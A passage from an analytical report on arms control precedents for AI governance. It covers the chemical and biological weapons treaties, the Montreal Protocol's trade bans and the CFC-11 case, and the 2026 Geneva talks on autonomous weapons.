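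Critics reply that the two technologies differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the bomb could do, but experts still disagree about the dangers of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe, who recommend the comparison, add that more warheads bring a country little once it can survive an attack and strike back, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. The incentive to race, and to break any agreed limit, might therefore not fade as it did with warheads.

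Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. Few of the works she reviewed propose copying a nuclear institution unchanged. They use the nuclear case as a source of concepts for describing rivalry, as a warning about approaches that fail, and as proof that serious people once considered very bold schemes. If a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, it is still useful to find out why.

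This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the comparison outright, but it sets a low bar. If we can learn what to copy from the similarities and what to avoid from the differences, it is hard to say what would count against the analogy. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so they were likely to find it useful. A more demanding test would be to check whether the conditions of a specific claim, such as Coe and Vaynman's, hold for AI. Their theory predicts trouble for agreements when the controlled item is small, has civilian uses and is kept near other secrets. AI models fit that description closely, though the large data centres used to train them are easier to find.

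## Chemical weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer

Uranium enrichment plants are few and fairly easy to find. Toxic chemicals and microbes are harder to control, because thousands of factories and laboratories handle them for ordinary reasons. Governments have nevertheless agreed to two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons outright, and a third that phased out a whole family of industrial chemicals to protect the ozone layer. Nearly every state belongs to all three, but the treaties deal with cheaters and outsiders in very different ways.

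### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep making them. The chemist Ralf Trapp explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that many governments reserved the right to retaliate, which left little more than a promise not to strike first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans possession. It defines chemical weapons by their purpose, so any toxic chemical, including the chlorine that waterworks use by the tonne, is a weapon if its owner intends to use it as one.

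Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian sites that handle chemicals from the treaty's three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to compare sites with their declarations. It planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 241 for 2027, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

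If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection of any location on the other's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes (OPCW, *Executive Council*). Yet the Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. An accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the evidence is gone by the time inspectors arrive, the cheater looks innocent.

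The treaty also penalizes states that stay out by restricting their trade in chemicals. Members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them in either direction. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members need a certificate stating their final use, according to an American rule in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The prospect of losing export sales helped persuade the American chemical industry to support ratification. Even so, Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists four states outside the treaty: Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan, and Israel, which signed but never ratified. Egypt ties its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and restrictions on a few chemicals are unlikely to change its position.

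By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, and no other treaty has eliminated so many weapons under inspection. Eight states had declared weapons. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, reports that 14 states declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work.

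### Syria, Novichok and a divided membership

The total includes only what governments admitted to having. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that it joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes. Inspectors then oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons during a civil war, which they could hardly have done without cooperation between the United States and Russia. But President Assad's government had left much of its programme out of the declaration, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine.

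Cooperation between the two powers did not last. In 2015 the UN Security Council had created a team to identify the attackers. After the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. Western governments turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible. Two years later its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

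In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The penalty was slow, coming four years after the attacks, and light, since a government fighting for its survival can do without such rights.

Syria opened up to inspectors only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW team that identifies the perpetrators of chemical attacks first entered the country two months later, seven years after it was created. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more, according to Newsday (2026). On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* (2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction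 of 42 previously undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The ban on chemical weapons was even harder to enforce against Russia itself. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the British finding that the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain did not request a challenge inspection, relying instead on its own sanctions and on its allies, who expelled Russian diplomats. In July 2026 it sanctioned seven more Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny,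 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks its system for handling violations worked well until Syria and Salisbury polarised the members. They used to settle nearly everything by consensus but now vote often, and a Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complained in China Daily (2025) of growing "politicization and division". In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the Executive Council, losing to Estonia and Poland. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, Russia's envoy objected that states with common military interests would hold more than a third of the seats. Decisions of substance need two-thirds of the council, so any 14 members can block one.

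Voting has caused bitterness within the OPCW, but under a consensus rule Russia could have protected Syria from any penalty. Another weakness is that the OPCW's staff can investigate only when a member asks. Its laboratories found CS three times in samples from the front line in Ukraine. CS is a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical, so it did not investigate who had used it.

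### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate, partly because violations are hard to detect. A weapons programme can start from a single vial and use the same fermenters as a vaccine factory, and its staff can destroy the evidence in hours. The Soviet Union also opposed intrusive inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, because it saw little military use for them and did not want poorer countries to copy them. It was willing to accept a ban it could not check because it expected to lose little if others cheated. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

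The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and since outsiders could not visit the site, some prominent Western scientists found the story plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

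In the repeated game from the first section, if secrecy delays others' response to a violation by 18 years, a government keeps the agreement only if its d, the weight it puts on next year compared with this one, is at least 0.96. If they respond after one year, 0.50 is enough. The treaty also gave Soviet leaders no way to check on the Americans, and some Soviet officials assumed that the United States had kept a secret programme too. An agreement without verification can therefore leave a security dilemma in place even when one side has disarmed.

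In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations from certain laboratories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its delegation argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme but expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence research. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts this kind of refusal. Supporters of the draft answered that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. That September, *The New York Times* reported that American defence researchers had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, which gave other governments a reason to want visits and the United States a reason to avoid them. Because the members decided by consensus, the American refusal was enough to end the talks.

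States returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. This figure overstates their progress, because they can withdraw agreement on any paragraph until they adopt the whole report. The remaining text concerns the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus, sanctions, and whether any verification measures could be legally binding, a phrase the United States questioned. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states still disagree about how far exporters may restrict trade in biological materials.

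Even if every state accepted the draft, no inspectors would be sent out. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, and a third group would keep discussing verification. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that AI had recently designed viruses not seen in nature and that the rules were falling behind. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have started to wonder whether another forum would be better, and CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice.

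CBW Events nonetheless gives the treaty much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible, since few governments now defend such weapons in public. But the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of militaries' old doubts about weapons that act slowly and can infect the side that releases them.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of treaties between states

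On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released sarin on five Tokyo underground trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had recruited chemists, bought materials through front companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce sarin by the tonne. It had also tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill.

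Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1982, but this did not stop Aum Shinrikyo from attempting an anthrax attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Even if it had been, routine inspectors would have visited declared factories, not the cult's compound, and a challenge inspection would have required another government to suspect what was going on there. The Japanese police were much better placed to intervene. Late in 1994 they found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the compound, but they moved cautiously because the cult was a registered religion. They were about to raid the compound when the cult attacked.

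Treaties can still require governments to act against such groups. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to criminalize what it prohibits, which gives police grounds to intervene before an attack, and its reporting rules make large purchases of certain chemicals easier to notice. In 2004 the Security Council extended a similar duty to all states through Resolution 1540. According to the OPCW, 131 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had comprehensive laws by November 2025, but 62 had partial laws or none.

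### The Montreal Protocol and the price of staying out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), pollutants that destroy the ozone shielding the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The damage is global wherever the gas escapes, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. The original agreement required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every UN member state had joined by 2009.

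Part of the explanation is that the largest economies had good reason to act whatever other countries did. A 1988 US government estimate put the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs on its own at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoiding deaths from skin cancer, against costs of about $21 billion. On those figures, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, but poorer countries were, because they had more urgent uses for their money and had only begun to buy refrigerators in large numbers.

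The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), explains how the treaty changed countries' incentives to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling to them, and also stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Each new member therefore increased the trade lost by countries outside the treaty. Suppose, hypothetically, that joining costs a country 4 more than the benefit it gets from its own cuts, and that each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.1. With 20 members, an outsider loses only 2 and stays out. With more than 40, it loses more than 4 and does better to join. The trade bans turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game.

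To get past that tipping point, the treaty came into force only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett also stresses that the threat to ban trade with outsiders was credible. Without the bans, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, so imposing them protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer. Many sanctions lack this credibility because they hurt the country that imposes them, which gives it an incentive to let them lapse.

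Trade bans alone would have forced poor countries to pay for a problem that rich ones had caused. China and India refused to join on those terms. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both countries then joined. Poorer members also got ten more years to comply. In the example above, a payment of 3 reduces the net cost of joining from 4 to 1, and the tipping point drops from 40 members to 10. Barrett argues that the bans, which made staying out expensive, worked best when combined with payments that made joining fair.

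Substitutes made it cheaper to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and expected to sell the replacements. A ban could therefore create a market for firms that might otherwise have fought it. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to phase down.

### The CFC-11 episode

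By 2010 the protocol had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen at an increasing rate as old foam and refrigerators leaked their remaining gas. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, based on measurements from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's network of remote stations. They inferred that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and the pattern suggested new production in eastern Asia.

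Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan and a computer model of the winds to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had posed as buyers and found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam companies, destroyed illegal production plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

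Scientists could discover the violation without inspectors entering China because the gas drifted across the border. Measuring it revealed nothing about military bases or company secrets, so the conflict between verification and secrecy that troubles arms control hardly arose. Small firms had apparently cheated for profit, while the Chinese government had little to gain from the cheating and had a reputation and a place in the treaty to protect. It acted against the firms, as treaties rely on states to act against groups like Aum. Still, the rise in emissions went undiscovered for about six years, and the monitoring stations were too sparse to locate the rest of the new emissions.

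### What each agreement had that the others lacked

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others learn of cheating | Declarations and inspections | Intelligence and defectors | National reports and air samples |
| How members decide | Vote if consensus fails | Consensus | Vote if consensus fails |
| Cost of staying out | Lost trade in some chemicals | None | Lost trade in CFCs and products containing them |
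| Help with the cost of complying | Mostly training and equipment | Small voluntary programmes | A fund for the extra cost |

Of the three treaties, only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors with a right to enter factories and military sites, which it needed because nobody can see a stockpile from outside. The Montreal Protocol had a serious penalty for countries that did not join, money for members that could not afford to comply, and companies that stood to profit from the change. Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in about three years, while the chemical treaty, with its long rules on inspection, took more than a decade. That speed gave them a clear prohibition early, but they have spent the half-century since then trying to add a way to check compliance.

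Famous successes are a biased sample from which to draw lessons for other agreements, including any on AI chips. People study the Montreal Protocol because it worked. If trade bans, funds and inspectors also appear in treaties that failed, their presence in a successful one is little evidence that they made it succeed. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) argues that states tend to sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the task was easy. The American figures on CFCs are consistent with this, as is the American decision to give up biological weapons before the treaty existed.

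Comparing the two weapons treaties gives some evidence of whether inspectors matter, since the treaties have similar members and purposes but only one has inspectors. Yet negotiators left inspectors out of the biological treaty partly because germs are harder to find than chemical stockpiles, and that difficulty could explain some of the difference in results. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which failed, is a useful comparison with the ozone treaty. Kyoto's negotiators adopted Montreal's targets and timetables for rich countries but not its trade restrictions. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was about to miss its target. Barrett thinks the lack of enforcement was a central flaw, though he doubts that trade bans could have worked as well for greenhouse gases, because almost everything countries trade takes energy to make.

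## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban arms that most governments were ready to give up. Rules for autonomous weapons are harder to agree on because the leading military powers are developing these weapons and expect to need them. Diplomats have discussed such rules in Geneva for more than a decade. Their latest conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to draft a text that may or may not become law.

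### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention contains few rules. Its members add more through protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. The five protocols so far, none of which provides for inspectors, cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

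Supporters of a rule on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used these weapons in war. The precedent is encouraging, but agreement was easy because few generals planned to build their forces around blinding lasers, and the United States had renounced them shortly before the protocol was adopted.

The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so one reluctant state can block a decision. In a simple model, possible texts range from 0 (no new rule) to 10 (a complete ban), and every government prefers texts closer to its own ideal. A government whose ideal is 1 will block any text above 2, because such a text is further from its ideal than having no new rule. Even if the other 127 governments want an 8, the strictest text that can pass is a 2. A majority vote could produce an 8, but the objector would probably not join.

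In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on weapons that could kill without a human decision. That November the CCW's members agreed to hold informal talks, which began in 2014. They later created a group of governmental experts, open to all members. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which confirmed that international humanitarian law, which requires armies to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm, applies to autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2021 failed to agree to start negotiating a treaty. In 2023 the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" to mean any agreed text, from a treaty to voluntary guidelines.

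UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by 2026. He called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to WZDM, an American radio station.

### What is an autonomous weapon, and who controls it?

Governments argue about the definition because it determines which of them would have to give something up. Many navies have guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel has long sold the Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them. A broad definition covers weapons like these, while a narrow one may cover nothing that any army wants. China proposed a very narrow one in 2022, suggesting a ban on weapons with five features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they learn on their own to exceed human expectations. Commanders have little use for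 a weapon they cannot switch off, so China would have given up almost nothing under this ban.

A draft by the experts, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), still mentioned "potential modification of this characterization" and the possible exclusion of some systems. The experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account of the conference and its documents, the description covers lethal systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. On that reading, it covers a drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley, but not a missile that steers itself towards a tank picked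 by the crew firing it.

Governments also disagree about what people must do when they use such a weapon. Campaigners have argued since 2013 for "meaningful human control". They usually mean that a person should understand how the weapon will behave, limit where, when and what it attacks, and be able to intervene. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its military policy. A commander can exercise such judgment before launch, by deciding that a weapon suits a particular target and area, without supervising each attack. American officials add that constant control does not guarantee care, since a person under fire may aim worse than a machine.

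Negotiators tried to compromise with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the argument continued. At informal consultations in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not permit this kind of control, according to *CCW Report vol 14 no 1*, a bulletin by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Others complained that the draft had lost earlier wording on whether a weapon was predictable, reliable and traceable.

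The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September. It calls for a responsible chain of human command, limits on target types and on the duration and area of operations, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also warns against biased data and against relying too readily on a machine's judgment. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the group, called the agreement "an important step", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

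Russia and the United States had weakened the text first. The Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* said *The Washington Post* had reported that the two countries removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation, for attention to ethics, and for a person to check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack. It added that other outlets attributed the claim to the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In a paper for the November conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, similarly criticized the experts for restating general legal principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict.

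### The positions in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what the experts should do next. The table compares the main proposals with the conference's decision, based on details from 日本時事新聞.

| | Text to be written | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states led by Austria and others | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
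| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 days a year |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama argued that governments should settle their remaining differences during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, offered negotiators an extra year. The treaty advocate Magnus Løvold described Schialer's plan in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Norway wanted any mandate to mention prohibitions, and Egypt wanted a fixed end date.

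Britain, France and Germany supported negotiations but wanted to leave the legal form of the result open. France and Germany had earlier joined other European states in proposing to ban weapons that operate entirely outside human command and to regulate the rest. Britain had long maintained that existing law was adequate. Leaving the legal form open allowed the three countries to support the same negotiations without settling that difference.

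In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is reasonable, since the CCW has not added a protocol since 2003. The point about speed is weaker, because the American timetable allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version. Peru's plan would have produced a draft protocol a year earlier, though states would then have needed time to ratify it.

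Russia also considered existing law sufficient. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia cited its 2024 paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus. In October its foreign ministry had rejected an immediate ban and the "efforts of radically minded states", according to Kommersant. Israel, too, considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

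China and India have committed themselves less firmly. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not on their development, and it defines these weapons narrowly, as described above. It abstained when the UN voted on the subject in October 2026. India has called a binding treaty premature and has argued that the discussion belongs in the CCW because the main military powers are all members. The CCW decides by consensus, so governments with doubts can let others object, and their silence is weak evidence that they would accept a treaty.

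The Red Cross proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. The second is weapons aimed at people, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a machine may fail to recognise that they are. The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons within limits, such as restrictions on where and for how long they operate.

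In their statements, the United States and Russia questioned whether new law is needed and did not express a fear that others would break it, so better verification would not overcome their objection. Verification would become important if they changed their minds, because the same drone can fly under remote control or choose its own targets depending on its software, and an inspector would not know whether its owner changed that software after the inspection. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that armies would resist inspections of targeting software, since these would reveal how their weapons work and how to deceive them. Fear of cheating could therefore be the next obstacle in the talks.

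### The conference and its result

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had also refused to approve the agenda of an expert meeting in March 2022, shortly after it invaded Ukraine. At the CCW's annual meeting in 2025, delegates skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5*.

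The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the 2026 conference, so they could not carry out their five-yearly review of how the convention and its protocols are working. They could still negotiate over autonomous weapons, but one member's objection also prevented them from discussing mines, incendiary weapons and the other subjects of existing protocols.

Peru's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how its wording weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its main provisions in square brackets to show that they were not agreed. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday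 morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Whether or not that was true, the position was effective, because a delegation that cannot concede leaves the others to choose between a weaker text and no text at all.

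The session ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. The experts now have two years to draft, by consensus, an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether that law needs further development. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 they will report to the CCW's members and are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

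The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The new mandate is some progress, since it calls for a text, while the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. But the experts must also agree on their 2028 recommendation by consensus, so the states that resisted the word "negotiate" can also keep the word "protocol" out of it.

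One possible reason opponents of a treaty accepted any mandate is that a complete failure would have encouraged the majority to negotiate elsewhere, where no state has a veto. Opponents can shape a text in the Geneva talks, but could only denounce it from outside if the majority negotiated without them.

### What 163 votes and 98 states amount to

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference ended, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. The General Assembly decides by majority, so they could not stop the resolution. In Geneva, any one of them except North Korea, which does not belong to the CCW, could have blocked a decision.

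The Assembly has backed resolutions on the subject by similar majorities since December 2023, when it passed the first by 152 votes to 4, with India among the opponents. It passed a second in 2024 by 166 to 3. The United States, one of the states whose participation would matter most, voted in favour both times but against in 2025 and 2026.

The October resolution only urged the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold quotes it. The vote is often treated as a vote for a treaty, but a state could support that wording and still prefer voluntary guidelines. The resolution also did not propose moving the talks to another forum.

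A count during the conference is a closer measure of support for binding law. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots used the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist described the 98 states as supporting or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim. Being open to negotiation commits a government to very little. Still, far fewer states openly opposed binding rules, and 98 states are more than enough to write a treaty without the opponents.

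### Leaving the CCW

The majority has several ways around a veto, including one in the convention itself. Article 8 lets a member propose a new protocol and requires the UN to call a conference, open to all states, if a majority of members agree. The CCW has 128 members, so a majority is 65. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is only one more than needed, and some of those governments may not want to call a conference that the United States and Russia oppose. The conference would also have to agree on its own voting rules.

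States can also get around a consensus rule by taking a treaty to the UN General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined.

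States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a full ban within about a year. They met in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not sign when it failed to get them. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel are also outside the treaty.

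Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's members failed to agree on a mandate in 2006. More than a hundred states have joined the resulting 2008 treaty. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker set of rules in the CCW, but about 50 states refused because they feared these rules would make the weapons respectable again. The consensus rule, which can block a strong treaty in the CCW, can therefore also protect one made elsewhere.

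Both treaties achieved a good deal without the great powers. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and only about a dozen still do or keep the right to. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions. The treaties also seem to have influenced some states that did not join. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines for many years, and its last manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, citing weak demand and the political climate.

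The number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war is harder to interpret. Monitors recorded more than 9,000 casualties in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, but about 6,000 in 2024. Mine clearance and the end of several wars contributed to the fall, so the treaty was not the only cause. New wars contributed to the rise, including the one in Ukraine, where Russia has laid mines on a huge scale. The United States, which still has not joined either treaty, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

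Several of Russia's neighbours have since decided that keeping to these bans had become too dangerous. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia left the mine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty, although a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

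Russia had never joined, so these governments had always accepted limits that did not bind the state that most concerned them. None of them had discovered another member cheating, but they came to expect that the limits would do them more harm if Russia invaded, much as the earlier assurance game predicts when a state comes to fear being exploited. Fear of Russia is not enough on its own to explain why a state leaves, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties. More than 160 states remain in the mine treaty.

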